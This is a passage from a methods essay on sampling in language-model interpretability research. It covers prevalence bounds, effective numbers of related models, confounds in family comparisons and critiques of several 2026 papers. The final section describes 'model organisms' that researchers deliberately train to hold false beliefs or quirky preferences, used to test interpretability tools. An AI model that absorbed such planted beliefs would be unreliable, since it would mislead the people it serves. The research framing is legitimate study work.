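| 3 | 37% | 47% | 51% |
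| 5 | 55% | 61% | 33% |
| 14 | 81% | 82% | 4% |
| 29 | 90% | 90% | 0.2% |

The first bound rises above 50% once five models have been studied without an exception, above 80% after 14, and above 90% after 29. If a fifth of all models have some variant, a study of three models has about an even chance of missing it and reporting no exceptions.

The sample size is the number of models tested. In Thavarasa and Sukumar's study of conditional rules, 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language passed, but they came from only three models. Treating the combinations as 18 separate models would give a lower bound of 76% on the share of models that would pass. With three models, the bound is 37% at best.

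### Where the next model will peak

Many layerwise findings are about a position, so it matters how far that position varies between models. In an invented example, the layer profiles of three models peak at relative depths 0.45, 0.55 and 0.70. The mean is 0.57 and the standard deviation *s* is 0.126.

The 95% confidence interval for the average over the whole population is

mean ± *t* × *s* / √*n* = 0.57 ± 4.30 × 0.126 / √3,

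which runs from 0.25 to 0.88. The multiplier *t* comes from the one-sample *t*-test, which Dowding and Haufe (2017), in *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics*, describe for repeated measurements of the brain. It depends on *n* − 1, which is 2 here. If we knew the standard deviation exactly, the multiplier would be 1.96 and the interval would run only from 0.42 to 0.71. The rest of the width reflects how poorly three values determine the spread.

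Someone who wants to know where the next model will peak needs a prediction interval, which also allows for the variation of a single model around the average:

mean ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*).

The interval runs from −0.06 to 1.19. Relative depth lies between 0 and 1, so the interval excludes no layer.

Measuring more models narrows the confidence interval much more than the prediction interval. With 27 models and the same standard deviation, a researcher would know the average to within 0.05. The prediction interval would still run from 0.30 to 0.83, because individual models would vary as much as before. The prediction interval is the relevant one for choosing a steering layer in an unmeasured model.

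Real results can be closer together, as with the condition peaks that Thavarasa and Sukumar found for English prompts, at relative depths 0.65, 0.56 and 0.64. The confidence interval for the average runs from 0.50 to 0.73, which supports their finding that the truth value appears around or past the middle. The prediction interval runs from 0.38 to 0.85, so in a new model with 48 layers, the peak could lie anywhere from about layer 18 to layer 41.

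Both intervals assume that peaks are normally distributed, and three values are too few to check this or to rule out that the peaks fall into two separate groups.

### Why more prompts can't replace more models

A common response to a small roster is to run each model on more prompts. This makes the measurement of each model more precise, but it leaves the differences between models as large as they were. Suppose a researcher measures *n* models on *k* prompts each, and each prompt gives its own estimate of the peak. Then

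variance of the mean = (between-model variance) / *n* + (within-model variance) / (*n* × *k*).

Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, use the same structure for experiments on people, with participants in place of models and trials in place of prompts. Increasing *k* shrinks only the second term, so the sum can't fall below the first term, which only more models can reduce.

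In an invented example, the standard deviation is 0.12 between models and 0.30 between prompts within a model. The standard error is the square root of the variance of the mean.

| Models | Prompts per model | Total measurements | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.069 |
| 12 | 25 | 300 | 0.039 |

A hundred times as many prompts barely changes the standard error. Spreading the original 300 measurements over 12 models almost halves it.

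Pooling the 300 measurements from three models as though they were independent would give a standard error of about 0.02, less than a third of the true value. Dowding and Haufe warn against such pooling because measurements of the same subject share a distribution, which differs between subjects.

Testing more prompts helps if the claim is only about the three models. It also helps establish whether each model shows the pattern.

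### Clark's fixed-effect fallacy

Psychology had this problem before interpretability research did, with words instead of models. In 1973 Herbert Clark criticised psychologists for testing many people on a few words and then drawing conclusions about the whole language. He called this error the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers treat a fixed effect as constant across the population, while a random effect varies from one member to the next.

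Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell a thought experiment that Clark took from an earlier paper by Coleman. Suppose people perform a task such as spelling equally well on nouns and verbs overall. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people on them, and finds that they do significantly better on the nouns. Another picks different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Each result would hold up with new participants and the same words, but it applies only to those words, because the analysis ignored variation between words and allowed only for variation between people.

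In simulations, Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that the usual tests could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases. At a 5% significance level, at least half of the experiments with no real effect would give a significant result in those cases.

Ball and colleagues showed that the fallacy also affects tests of language models. They asked GPT-4 how many times "mango" appeared in a random list of mangoes and peaches. With 15 items per list, it answered correctly 61.2% of the time. Its accuracy was 88.6% when the question came after the list instead of before it, 53.6% when "airedale" and "aspidistra" replaced the fruit, and 31.8% when mangoes made up 70% of the items on average. Each figure comes from 500 lists, so the 61.2% has a conventional margin of error of about 4 percentage points. That margin covers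 only the random choice of lists, and Ball and colleagues conclude that it is a lower bound on the real uncertainty about whether the model can count.

GPT-4's accuracy in 2024 doesn't show how well current models count, but the statistical point still holds. Ball and colleagues also used only one model, so their results show variation between versions of a task but not between models. In a study of three models and a thousand prompts, the models correspond to Clark's words. If the analysis treats the models as fixed, even a tiny *p*-value supports a conclusion only about those three models.

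Models can differ substantially. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models on 15 benchmarks in up to 63 languages and estimated how much of the variation in scores came from each source. On tests of understanding and knowledge, 66.7% came from differences between models. On reasoning tests, the largest share, 46.3%, came from the interaction of model and benchmark, meaning that a model's advantage depended on the benchmark. These results concern task scores and don't show how much layer profiles vary. The estimate of variation between models is also uncertain because the study included only seven.

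### Typical and average effects in brain imaging

Brain-imaging researchers faced the same choice in the 1990s, when scans were expensive and studies had few participants. In *How Many Subjects Constitute a Study?*, Friston, Holmes and Worsley (1999) distinguished between claims about what is typical of a population and claims about its average. They argued that a few subjects are enough to identify a typical, qualitative feature of normal brain anatomy, using a fixed-effects model or a conjunction analysis, which looks for places where every subject shows an effect. Estimating an average, for example to compare patients with healthy people, requires random effects and more subjects. A technical report from FMRIB, the brain-imaging centre in Oxford, mentions that some researchers had suggested 12 to 15 subjects for a random-effects study, and that a power analysis gave a figure of about 20.

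Most layerwise claims based on three models resemble claims about what is typical of models, so the argument from conjunction analysis appeals to interpretability researchers. Later papers showed that it needs care. A conjunction analysis usually tests the hypothesis that there is no effect anywhere. Friston, Penny and Glaser (2005) pointed out in *Conjunction revisited* that rejecting this hypothesis supports only the conclusion that there is at least one effect.

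Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, found a related problem in decoding studies, the brain-imaging counterpart of probing. Researchers train a classifier to tell from a person's brain activity which kind of stimulus the person saw, then often use a *t*-test to check whether the average accuracy across people is above chance. An estimate can fall below chance by bad luck, but a person's true accuracy can't, because brain activity can't contain less than no information. The true average can therefore equal chance only if every person is at chance. Rejecting the hypothesis that the average is at chance shows that some people have the effect, but not how many.

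The same applies to probes. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 70% in a fifth of all models and 50%, or chance, in the rest. The average is 54%, and a *t*-test on enough models would find this significantly above chance, although four out of five models contain nothing the probe can use. Peak depth doesn't have this problem because it can vary in both directions around the average.

Allefeld and colleagues recommend estimating prevalence instead. They adapted a method that Friston and others had introduced in 1999. For probes in *n* models, it would work as follows:

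1. Find the lowest of the *n* probe accuracies.
2. Calculate *p*, the probability that a model without the information would reach at least this accuracy by chance. The researcher can estimate it by retraining the probe many times on shuffled labels.
3. If a share γ of models has the information, the probability that a randomly drawn model reaches this accuracy is at most (1 − γ)*p* + γ. Models without the information reach it with probability *p*, and those with it reach it at most every time.
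4. The probability that all *n* models reach it is at most [(1 − γ)*p* + γ]ⁿ. Set this equal to the significance level α and solve for γ.

The result is a lower bound on prevalence:

γ₀ = (α^(1/*n*) − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

With three models and α = 0.05, the first term is 0.368. If the weakest of the three results has a *p* near zero, the bound is 37%, as in the simple calculation. If that result is just significant (*p* = 0.05), the bound is 34%, and if its *p* is 0.20, the bound is 21%. In the last case, the probability that three models without the information would all do so well is 0.20³, or 0.008. A researcher could then confidently reject the claim that no model has the information, but could not rule out that three quarters of models lack it.

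Even perfect data can't raise the bound above α^(1/*n*). Allefeld and colleagues propose calling an effect typical if a majority of the population has it. With three or four models, the bound can't exceed half, so this method can't establish that a finding is typical. They illustrated the method with scans of 12 people who looked at pictures of objects. The bound reached 70%, the highest value possible with their number of subjects and reshuffles, in about half of the brain locations where at least some people's activity carried information about the object's category.

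Ince and colleagues estimate prevalence with a Bayesian method that doesn't need unanimous results. A researcher first runs a significance test on each participant separately and counts the positives. If the test has a false positive rate α, the probability of a positive result in a randomly chosen participant is

θ = (1 − γ)α + γ.

If *k* of *n* participants test positive, the most probable prevalence under a uniform prior is

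(*k*/*n* − α) / (1 − α).

The table shows this for three models, each tested with a 5% false positive rate. The range leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of the distribution.

| Models showing X | Most probable prevalence | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 45–99% |
| 2 of 3 | 65% | 21–90% |
| 1 of 3 | 30% | 6–74% |
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 1–53% |

The lower limit for three out of three is 45%, slightly below the earlier 47%, because the formula allows for false positives. Even the ranges for three out of three and none out of three overlap. If X occurred in half of all models, neither result would be very surprising.

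Ince and colleagues argue that strong results in a few individuals can be better evidence than a weak average over many. In one of their simulations, a *t*-test on the average of 50 participants gives a *p*-value of 0.008. They compare this with two significant results among five participants, which they say has a probability of 0.0012 if nobody has the effect. But 0.0012 is the probability of three or more significant results. The probability of two or more is 0.023, which is higher than 0.008, so the comparison supports their argument if three of the five results are significant, but not if only two are. These probabilities count only against the hypothesis that nobody has the effect.

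Their method is especially useful when an effect occurs at different positions in different individuals. They simulated brain recordings from 20 people who all responded to a stimulus, but at different times between 100 and 400 milliseconds. The average response was not significant at any single moment. Testing each person across the whole period, with a correction for the number of moments tested, gave an estimated prevalence of 100%, with a 96% interval from 85 to 100%. Similarly, every model might process a property at some layer even if no single relative depth showed an effect on average. Researchers could then report a high prevalence of processing at some layer, but not at any particular depth.

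This method estimates the share of models in which a particular test would detect the effect. A test on 20 prompts misses weak effects that a test on 500 would find, so two studies of the same population could correctly report different prevalences if they used different numbers of prompts.

### A population without a list

All these calculations assume that models are drawn at random from a list of all language models, which nobody has. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), which tested 41 open-weight models, says it is unclear what a representative sample would look like.

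Researchers could list the members of some populations, such as all open-weight models above a certain size that appeared in a public repository before a certain date, and draw from that list. But many entries in such a repository are modified copies of the same few models, so drawing entries at random would favour the families that people modify most. Drawing developers at random would give a small laboratory the same chance as a large one. If the claim is about the models people use, researchers should weight each model by its use. A property that is common in one of these populations may be rare in another.

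Claims about "transformers" or "language models" usually cover models that nobody has trained. Existing models are a selection from all possible ones, because developers release models that perform well and that they can sell or promote, and they copy designs that worked for others. If two released models share a pattern, it may follow from predicting text or from a design choice that most developers currently make. A random sample of released models couldn't separate these explanations, because most models in it would share that design choice. The mix of released models also changes over time, so even a perfect sample from 2020 would describe a different population from today's.

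Closed models lower the bound further. If they make up half of the population, a lower bound of 37% among the open models falls to 18% for the whole population, since the closed models might all lack the pattern. To get a higher bound, a researcher has to assume that the pattern is as common in closed models as in open ones, which may be true but can't be confirmed by measuring open models.

The 37% figure therefore applies to an ideal study, and real studies of three models don't have that sampling guarantee. Any stronger conclusion needs other reasons to expect that models are alike.

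### The case for a few subjects studied in depth

If nobody can define the population, researchers could stop trying to estimate its properties. Smith and Little (2018) make a similar case for psychology in *Small is beautiful*. They ask what it means to estimate a parameter of a vaguely described population, and argue that psychologists should mainly look for lawful relationships within individuals. They recommend testing a few people many times and treating each person as a replication of the experiment.

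Smith and Little cite Hermann Ebbinghaus, who tested only himself in the 19th century to discover how forgetting slows over time, and Gustav Fechner, who did most of his work on perception the same way. The laws they found have both held for over a century. Papers on vision still often report only two or three observers, many of them members of the laboratory, and Smith and Little see no sign of a replication crisis in that field. These successes show that testing few people doesn't prevent lasting discoveries, but Smith and Little acknowledge that they don't prove small studies are generally reliable, since the failures have been forgotten.

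*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, a tutorial on statistical power, is stricter. It argues that underpowered studies mostly produce missed effects and false positives, and that the expense of testing doesn't justify running them. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because power depends on the claim. A study that tests three models on thousands of prompts each can have excellent power to detect an effect within each model, but very little to estimate an average across models.

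Smith and Little attribute the success of small studies to strong measurement, strong theory and good control of error. Language models are ideal for controlling error because researchers can freeze a model's weights, repeat a prompt exactly and run any number of trials without fatigue affecting the results.

Measurement is weaker in interpretability than in vision science. Vision scientists measure thresholds on physical scales, such as contrast or duration, and have tested how the stimulus relates to the response. A probe or a logit lens also produces precise numbers, but how those numbers relate to the model's computation is less certain and can change between model families.

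Layerwise theories are also weaker than theories of vision. A good theory of vision predicts the shape of a curve, so data from even one observer can contradict it. Layerwise theories more often predict an order or a region, such as "the middle layers". Very different profiles can fit such a prediction, so each language model that agrees with it adds little support.

In vision science, careful measurements also differ little from one observer to the next, an observation that Smith and Little quote from the vision scientist John Ross. This advantage matters most for generalising, because it puts the between-subject term in the variance formula close to zero, and the floor almost disappears. If the standard deviation between models in the earlier example were 0.01 instead of 0.12, three models with 10,000 prompts each would be plenty, with a standard error of 0.006.

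Whether models are this similar depends on what researchers measure. A few models may be enough to establish the timing of attention to the previous token within Pythia, but not its layer. Factual recall and the response to steering also vary between families.

The defence of small samples therefore applies to claims about the models a researcher has studied. A thorough study of GPT-2 can establish how GPT-2 works, and other researchers can check the findings on the same model. The defence extends to other models only when models vary little, and researchers can't learn whether they do from one model or judge it well from three. Smith and Little themselves treat small and large samples as ends of a continuum, and suggest that the best design for many researchers lies in between.

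### Forty-one models chosen for variety

The 41-model study by Trott and colleagues shows what researchers can gain from a larger, deliberately chosen sample, though it tested behaviour and did not examine layers. An earlier study of the same task by some of the same researchers used a single closed OpenAI model, which has since been withdrawn.

The task was about false beliefs. In each story, one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it, either while the first watches or while the first is away. The model then completes a sentence such as "John believes the book is in the ...", where John is the first character. Trott and colleagues compared the probabilities of the old and new locations in 192 passages. A model is sensitive to what John knows if it favours the new location more when he saw the move than when he was away.

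The sample was 41 models from five families (Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5), chosen to vary in size, training method and developer. Where a family had both base models and versions trained to follow instructions, the sample included both. After correction for the number of tests, 14 of the 41 models (34%) showed significant sensitivity.

A smaller study's conclusion would have depended on which models it included. If someone picked three of the 41 models at random, there would be a 27% chance that none were sensitive to false beliefs, a 3% chance that all three were, and about a 70% chance that the sample was mixed. A researcher who tested only one model would have had about a one in three chance of reporting that language models are sensitive to false beliefs.

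An effect that is clear on average across models may not be detectable in most of them. When Trott and colleagues analysed all 41 models together, allowing the effect to vary between models, they found clear sensitivity on average, but about two thirds of the models didn't show it individually. Some of those models may have a real effect that was too weak to detect with 192 passages and a strict correction, so 34% is the share of models in which this test detected an effect.

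If the 41 models had been independent random draws, the 95% interval around 34% would run from about 22 to 49%. But Trott and colleagues selected the models for variety, so the share partly reflects their selection. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of parameters, so a sample with more large models would probably have produced a higher share. Suppose, for example, that 60% of large models and 10% of small ones show some pattern. The share would be 35% in a sample split evenly between large and small models, but 20% in one with four small models for each large one. The researchers therefore limit their claims to the models they observed.

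Choosing a variety of models is better for supporting claims about which properties of a model go with an effect. Trott and colleagues included models of many sizes, so they could separate the effect's association with size from its associations with the amount of training text and instruction tuning. Only the association with size was significant. However, the best model had 13 billion parameters and did better than a model from the same family with 32 billion.

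Testing a wide range of models also gives researchers a distribution to compare other results with. People and most models were more inclined to attribute a false belief to John after "John thinks" than after "John looks for". The human effect was at the 49th percentile of the 41 models. With three models, researchers could have said only how many were above the human value.

Trott and colleagues could include 41 models because their test needs only output probabilities, not measurements at each layer. The models come from only five families, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

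## Why related models count for less, and why two families cannot isolate a cause

Testing a second Llama model partly repeats the test of the first, because the two have much in common. Related models therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Relatedness also makes differences between families hard to explain, because two families that differ in one design choice usually differ in many others.

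### The effective number of models

The effective number of models is the number of independent models that would give as much information as a set of related ones. Suppose a study has *n* models in families of *m* models each. Let *r* be the correlation between two models of the same family, which is the share of all the variation between models that lies between families. It is close to 1 if families differ widely and the members of each are nearly alike. It is 0 if two models from the same family are no more alike than any other two. If σ² is the variance across single models, then

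variance of the mean = (σ² / *n*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

For independent models the variance would be σ² / *n*, so related models count as

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

If *r* = 0.8, twelve models in three families of four count as 12 / 3.4, or about 3.5 independent models. Adding more models from the same families barely helps, since even 100 per family would count as only 3.7 in total. Twelve models spread evenly over six families would count as 6.7. If all twelve models agree, the lower bound on prevalence is 78% when they are independent, but roughly 43% when they count as 3.5. If *r* were also 0.8 in the false-belief study, its 41 models from five families would count as about six.

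How much relatedness matters depends on the claim. The 36 Pythia models that Trott tested are a fairly large sample for a claim about Pythia alone, because whatever all Pythia models share is part of what the claim describes. But they are only one family, and with *r* = 0.8 they count as 1.2 independent models for a claim about language models in general.

The formula assumes that separate families are independent, but developers borrow from each other. DeepSeek built some of its R1 models from Qwen and Llama models, and TinyLlama has the same architecture as Llama. Nearly all families use the transformer architecture, which may make their models alike even before training. Usama and Chang compared the activations of 14 models in *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), using a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Similarity averaged 0.864 for versions with random weights and 0.612 for the trained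 models.

If two models from different families have a correlation *q*, the effective number becomes

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r* + (*n* − *m*)*q*).

With *q* = 0.2, the twelve models count as 2.4, and no number of families could count as more than 1/*q*, or five. The same limit applies when generalising from today's models to future ones.

### Agreement about truth in 14 models

Nobody knows *r* in advance, and estimating it takes several families with several members each. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, July 2026) had such a sample. It tested whether 14 models of up to about 3 billion parameters, from six families, represent truth in the same way.

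Vicidomini used pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and subtracted the activations for one from those for the other. The direction along which these differences are largest separates true statements from false ones. Vicidomini found a separate direction for each of 33 kinds of fact, such as citizenship or the continent of a place, and calculated the cosine similarity between each pair of directions. The table of these similarities shows how a model's truth directions relate to one another, and can be compared between models whose vectors have different lengths. The agreement between two models is the correlation between their tables, divided by the highest correlation that the noise in both would allow. The main figures use only the kinds of fact on which both models separated true from false reasonably well.

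All 91 pairs of models agreed to some extent, with an average agreement of 0.798. The average was 0.861 over the 15 pairs within a family and 0.786 over the 76 pairs across families. Vicidomini put the standard error of this difference at 0.020, which makes the difference 3.8 standard errors. Vicidomini retracted an earlier version's claim that the arrangement is identical across families, and now claims that it is largely shared, with a measurable part specific to each family.

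The paper doesn't explain how Vicidomini calculated the standard error. If individual agreements have a standard deviation of 0.07 to 0.10, treating the 91 pairs as independent would give a standard error between 0.02 and 0.03, so the reported 0.020 may rest on that assumption. But the pairs come from only 14 models, and each model appears in 13 pairs, so one unusual model can shift many pairs at once.

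The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B is such a model. Its agreement with its base model is 0.882, but its average over all 13 pairs is only 0.670, the lowest of the 14 models. Twelve of those pairs are across families, so removing this model would raise the cross-family average from 0.786 to about 0.81, while the within-family average would stay at 0.86. The family effect would shrink from 0.075 to about 0.05. This one model therefore accounts for about a third of the effect, and removing it changes the effect by more than the stated standard error.

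A sounder method would be to shuffle the family labels among the 14 models many times and see how often chance produces a difference as large as the real one. This keeps each model's pairs together, but it couldn't fix the composition of the sample. Ten of the 15 within-family pairs are between Qwen models, so "within a family" mostly means "within Qwen", and three of the five Qwen models are versions of the same size. The other five pairs come from Llama, Gemma and Granite, which makes 15 only if TinyLlama counts as a Llama model. The difference remains when the unusual Gemma model is removed, so Vicidomini was probably right to retract the stronger claim, but the size of the family effect is much less certain than 3.8 standard errors implies.

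The results for location are quite different in the same models. Vicidomini lists the layer at which the truth direction works best in each model. These peaks run from relative depth 0.36 to 0.63 over all 14 models, and from 0.36 to 0.59 within the Llama group alone. The usual estimate of *r* from these peaks is zero. Fourteen models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but there is no sign here that knowing a model's family helps to predict its peak layer. Researchers can't carry a value of *r* over from one measured property of a model to another.

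### The two-species argument

Biologists face the same problems when they compare species. In 1985 Joseph Felsenstein pointed out that species are not independent data points, because related species inherit traits from common ancestors. He imagined 40 species that fall into two groups of 20 close relatives. If the ancestors of the two groups differed in both body size and brain size, a plot of all 40 species would show a strong correlation between the two traits, even if there were none within either group. The correlation would come from a single difference between two ancestors. Felsenstein proposed analysing the differences between related species or branches instead, because each of these differences had evolved separately.

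Theodore Garland and Stephen Adolph applied similar reasoning to smaller studies in a 1994 paper titled "Why Not to Do Two-Species Comparative Studies". A biologist might find that a desert mouse loses less water than a forest mouse and conclude that the desert mouse has adapted to dry conditions. But any two species differ in almost every trait when measured precisely enough, so finding a difference is weak evidence of adaptation. Even without adaptation, the difference would go in the predicted direction half the time. The two mice also differ in diet, body size, ancestry and much else, any of which could be the cause. Measuring more mice of each species would make the difference more certain but wouldn't help identify its cause.

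The same argument applies to language models. If family A has one kind of attention and family B another, their layer profiles will differ somehow, and a prediction about the direction of the difference has an even chance of being right. Testing five model sizes from each family has the same effect as measuring more mice. To connect the difference with attention, researchers need several independent comparisons. The probability that five independent pairs of families, each with one family of each kind, would all differ in the predicted direction by chance is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Even with that result, attention would be only one possible cause if the same other design choices always accompanied it. This is likely, since developers often adopt a set of choices together.

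Two very different families are a much better test of whether a finding is general than two related models. *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum* (2026) used Pythia to develop a score for predicting which parts of a model are most sensitive to damage, then found that the score also worked best in Qwen2.5. This agreement is more impressive because the two families differ in many ways. But when two families disagree, any of their differences could be the reason.

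### Attention heads in Pythia and Qwen2.5

Two papers from May 2026 attributed differences between models to their attention design. In standard multi-head attention, every head computes its own queries, keys and values. Roughly, queries and keys determine which positions a head attends to, and values are the information it collects from those positions. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, called a key-value head, which saves memory.

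In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The models had to name the recipient in unfinished sentences like "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to", continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, and complete simple facts. Venkatesh switched off attention heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to reduce a model's performance by 80%.

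| Task | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Repeated sequences | no ability found, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Facts known to all three models of the family | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

Venkatesh concluded, with reasonable support, that attention type predicts how concentrated a mechanism is better than model size does. The pattern appeared in three quite different tasks, and the largest Qwen model was more concentrated than much smaller Pythia models, so size alone can't explain it. Grouped attention could cause this concentration, because a shared key-value head is a natural bottleneck. Venkatesh controlled for fact difficulty by running the test twice, once on the facts each model could recall and once on those every model in the family could recall. As a further control, Venkatesh switched off a randomly chosen head in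 a middle layer of Qwen, and this did not harm performance on the recipient task.

However, Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and recipe, and that isolating the effect of grouped attention would require models that differ only in whether they use it. According to *Scalar Smoothness*, the families also differ in their feedforward blocks and normalisation, and Pythia runs its attention and feedforward blocks in parallel while Qwen2.5 runs them in sequence. Venkatesh still considers grouped attention the simplest explanation. Six models from two families can't show that this explanation is right, because they provide only one comparison between families.

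Each ablation step also removes more in Qwen than in Pythia. In Qwen2.5, switching off one key-value head disables every query head that shares it, as Venkatesh notes in an appendix. Given the numbers of heads in these models, each step disables six or seven query heads in Qwen and one in Pythia. On the recipient task, the Pythia models lost 80% of their performance after losing two to five heads, fewer than one step disables in Qwen. If each step in the repeated-sequence task hit a different group, the two larger Qwen models lost 36 and 42 query heads, more than the 22 and 28 in Pythia. Counted in query heads, the difference in concentration disappears on the recipient task and may reverse on the repeated-sequence task.

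The difference between Pythia and Qwen remains large for facts, though not in every comparison. Ablating four heads in Pythia 6.9B caused 80% damage on the facts that this model recalled correctly, but it took 93 heads on the facts that every model in the family recalled correctly. The prompts also differed, since Pythia completed sentences and Qwen answered questions. For the smallest Qwen model, the text gives the number of ablations as eight in one place and one in another.

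In the two larger Qwen models, the critical heads are in the first layer (layer 0). Lad and colleagues found that deleting the first layer was catastrophic in GPT-2 and Pythia, and damage there may disrupt everything the model does. Venkatesh's head lists fit this explanation, because in both Qwen models the same key-value head is the most important for both naming recipients and recalling facts. A random middle-layer head is a poor control for this. A better test would be to switch off the critical head while the model reads unrelated text and see whether its predictions also collapse.

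The study also shows how little a model's family determines location. On the recipient task, the most important head was in layer 23, the last, in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but in layer 0 in the other two Qwen models, although all three use grouped attention. In the Pythia models, from smallest to largest, it was in layers 8, 12 and 16, at relative depths of 0.67, 0.50 and 0.50. Venkatesh describes this as a shift to deeper layers with size, which is true of the layer numbers but not of the relative depths.

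### The same models with opposite labels

*Convergence Without Understanding* reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Usama and Chang studied 16 models from eight families, mainly to test whether models with similar activations also reason in similar ways. In six of the models, they also switched off single attention heads at three depths and measured the flip rate, the share of 30 correctly answered problems whose answer changed. The table gives each model's highest flip rate for any head.

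| Model | Attention, according to the study | Highest flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | multi-head | 63% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | multi-head | 47% |
| Gemma-1-2B | multi-head | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | multi-head | 43% |
| Gemma-2-2B | grouped-query | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | grouped-query | 20% |

Usama and Chang infer that multi-head and grouped-query models distribute their computation differently, so findings from multi-head models may not transfer to grouped-query ones. Their design looks better than a comparison of two families because it covers six models of similar size from four families, and it includes Gemma models of both kinds, which holds the developer constant.

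But the labels for Qwen are wrong. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 12 query heads and 2 key-value heads for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 16 and 2 for the 3B model, so both use grouped-query attention. With the labels corrected, the grouped-query models have rates of 63, 43, 20 and 20%, and the two models still labelled multi-head have 47 and 43%. The grouped-query models now have both the highest and lowest rates, so the rates no longer cleanly separate the two groups.

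A version of Qwen2.5-1.5B had the most influential single head in both studies. Venkatesh took this as evidence about grouped-query attention, while Usama and Chang took it as evidence about multi-head attention. Both results could reflect something about this model or its family. They could also have different causes, because Usama and Chang silenced one query head at a time and left the others in its group active.

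The measured rates are also rough because they come from only 30 problems, so 20% is six changed answers and 63% is 19. The highest rate among dozens of heads is partly luck, and it will tend to be higher in models with more heads. Usama and Chang caution that the rates show how much a head matters in general, not whether it carries information about the correct answer. Their experiment is most defensible for its main purpose, which was to show that models with similar overall activations can still depend on single heads to very different degrees. That finding holds whatever kind of attention the models have.

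*Negative Before Positive* (May 2026) may mislabel the attention type of Llama-3.2-1B. It compares that model with Qwen2.5-1.5B to test multi-head against grouped-query attention, and calls the comparison approximate because the models also differ in size. But Choe and colleagues list Llama among the families with grouped-query attention, and Usama and Chang report the same for the 3B version. If the 1B version has it too, the comparison doesn't vary attention type. Before attributing a result to attention type, researchers can check each model's published configuration, which gives the numbers of query and key-value heads.

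### Seeds of one model

Training the same model several times with different random seeds shows how much a result varies when the design stays the same. In Trott's Pythia experiment, heads with the same function formed in different layers in different seeds. A difference between families needs an explanation only if it exceeds this variation between seeds. Suppose the peak layer has a standard deviation of one layer between seeds. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 layers, and about one pair in twenty will differ by more than 2.8 layers. If two families with one model each peak three layers apart, the gap is barely larger than chance would produce.

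Comparing training runs that differ only in random seed can't show what causes a larger difference between model families. These runs share one training recipe, so they also don't show how much other recipes would change the result. The variation between seeds in a small model may not match that in a large one.

### Models matched on everything but one factor

A developer could isolate the effect of attention by training two models on the same text with the same recipe and changing only the number of key-value heads. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes such a comparison for a recommendation model with a billion parameters and 14 attention heads. With 1, 2, 7 or 14 key-value groups, the final training loss was always 3.27 or 3.28. Because the losses are so close, researchers could look for internal differences between the four versions without worrying that one performs better.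 The report covers efficiency and loss but not internal differences, and findings from a recommendation model might not hold for a language model.

With small networks, researchers can vary several factors at once. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked whether networks store something specific to a word in a particular grammatical role, such as "walk" as a verb, beyond what they store about the word and about verbs in general. They created artificial languages and controlled how much of this specific information each contained. They then trained networks of five widths, with and without a nonlinear activation function, using five seeds for each combination, for a total of 37,800 runs.

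When a language contained no such specific information, the nonlinear networks still showed a small but detectable amount of it in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Linear networks of any width can't create it from such a language. Houghton and colleagues could therefore attribute the effect to the nonlinearity, which would be impossible with two finished language models. But their networks were less realistic than language models, with one hidden layer and a vocabulary of 600 tokens. A cause that operates in such a network may be too weak to notice in a transformer, or other causes may outweigh it.

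Existing models are sometimes approximately matched. Vicidomini compared TinyLlama with Llama-3.2-1B to test whether distillation affects the representation of truth. The models have the same architecture and similar sizes, but Meta distilled Llama-3.2-1B from a larger model, while TinyLlama's developers trained it from scratch. A full probe separated true from false statements equally well in both, scoring 0.831 where chance is 0.5. Vicidomini concluded that distillation had not measurably affected this property.

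TinyLlama and Llama-3.2-1B are imperfectly matched. TinyLlama has 22 layers and Llama-3.2-1B has 16, and their developers used different training text. Their equal scores are no easier to interpret than unequal ones would be, because distillation could have raised one model's score while some other difference lowered it. On a related measure, a single truth direction scored 0.748 in TinyLlama and 0.690 in Llama.

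### Variants of one base model

Starting from a finished model and training several variants of it takes much less compute. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues did this in *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026) with model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show some odd behaviour so that they can test whether interpretability tools detect it. The behaviours were believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts.

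The researchers used seven training methods to make 61 variants of two models with about a billion parameters, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Six methods trained the finished model on example conversations, documents, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with or without unrelated text mixed in. The seventh added the behaviour during one stage of the model's original training. Stronger behaviours are easier to detect, so the researchers adjusted the training until the variants showed each behaviour about equally often, in most cases within 6 percentage points of the seventh method's rate.

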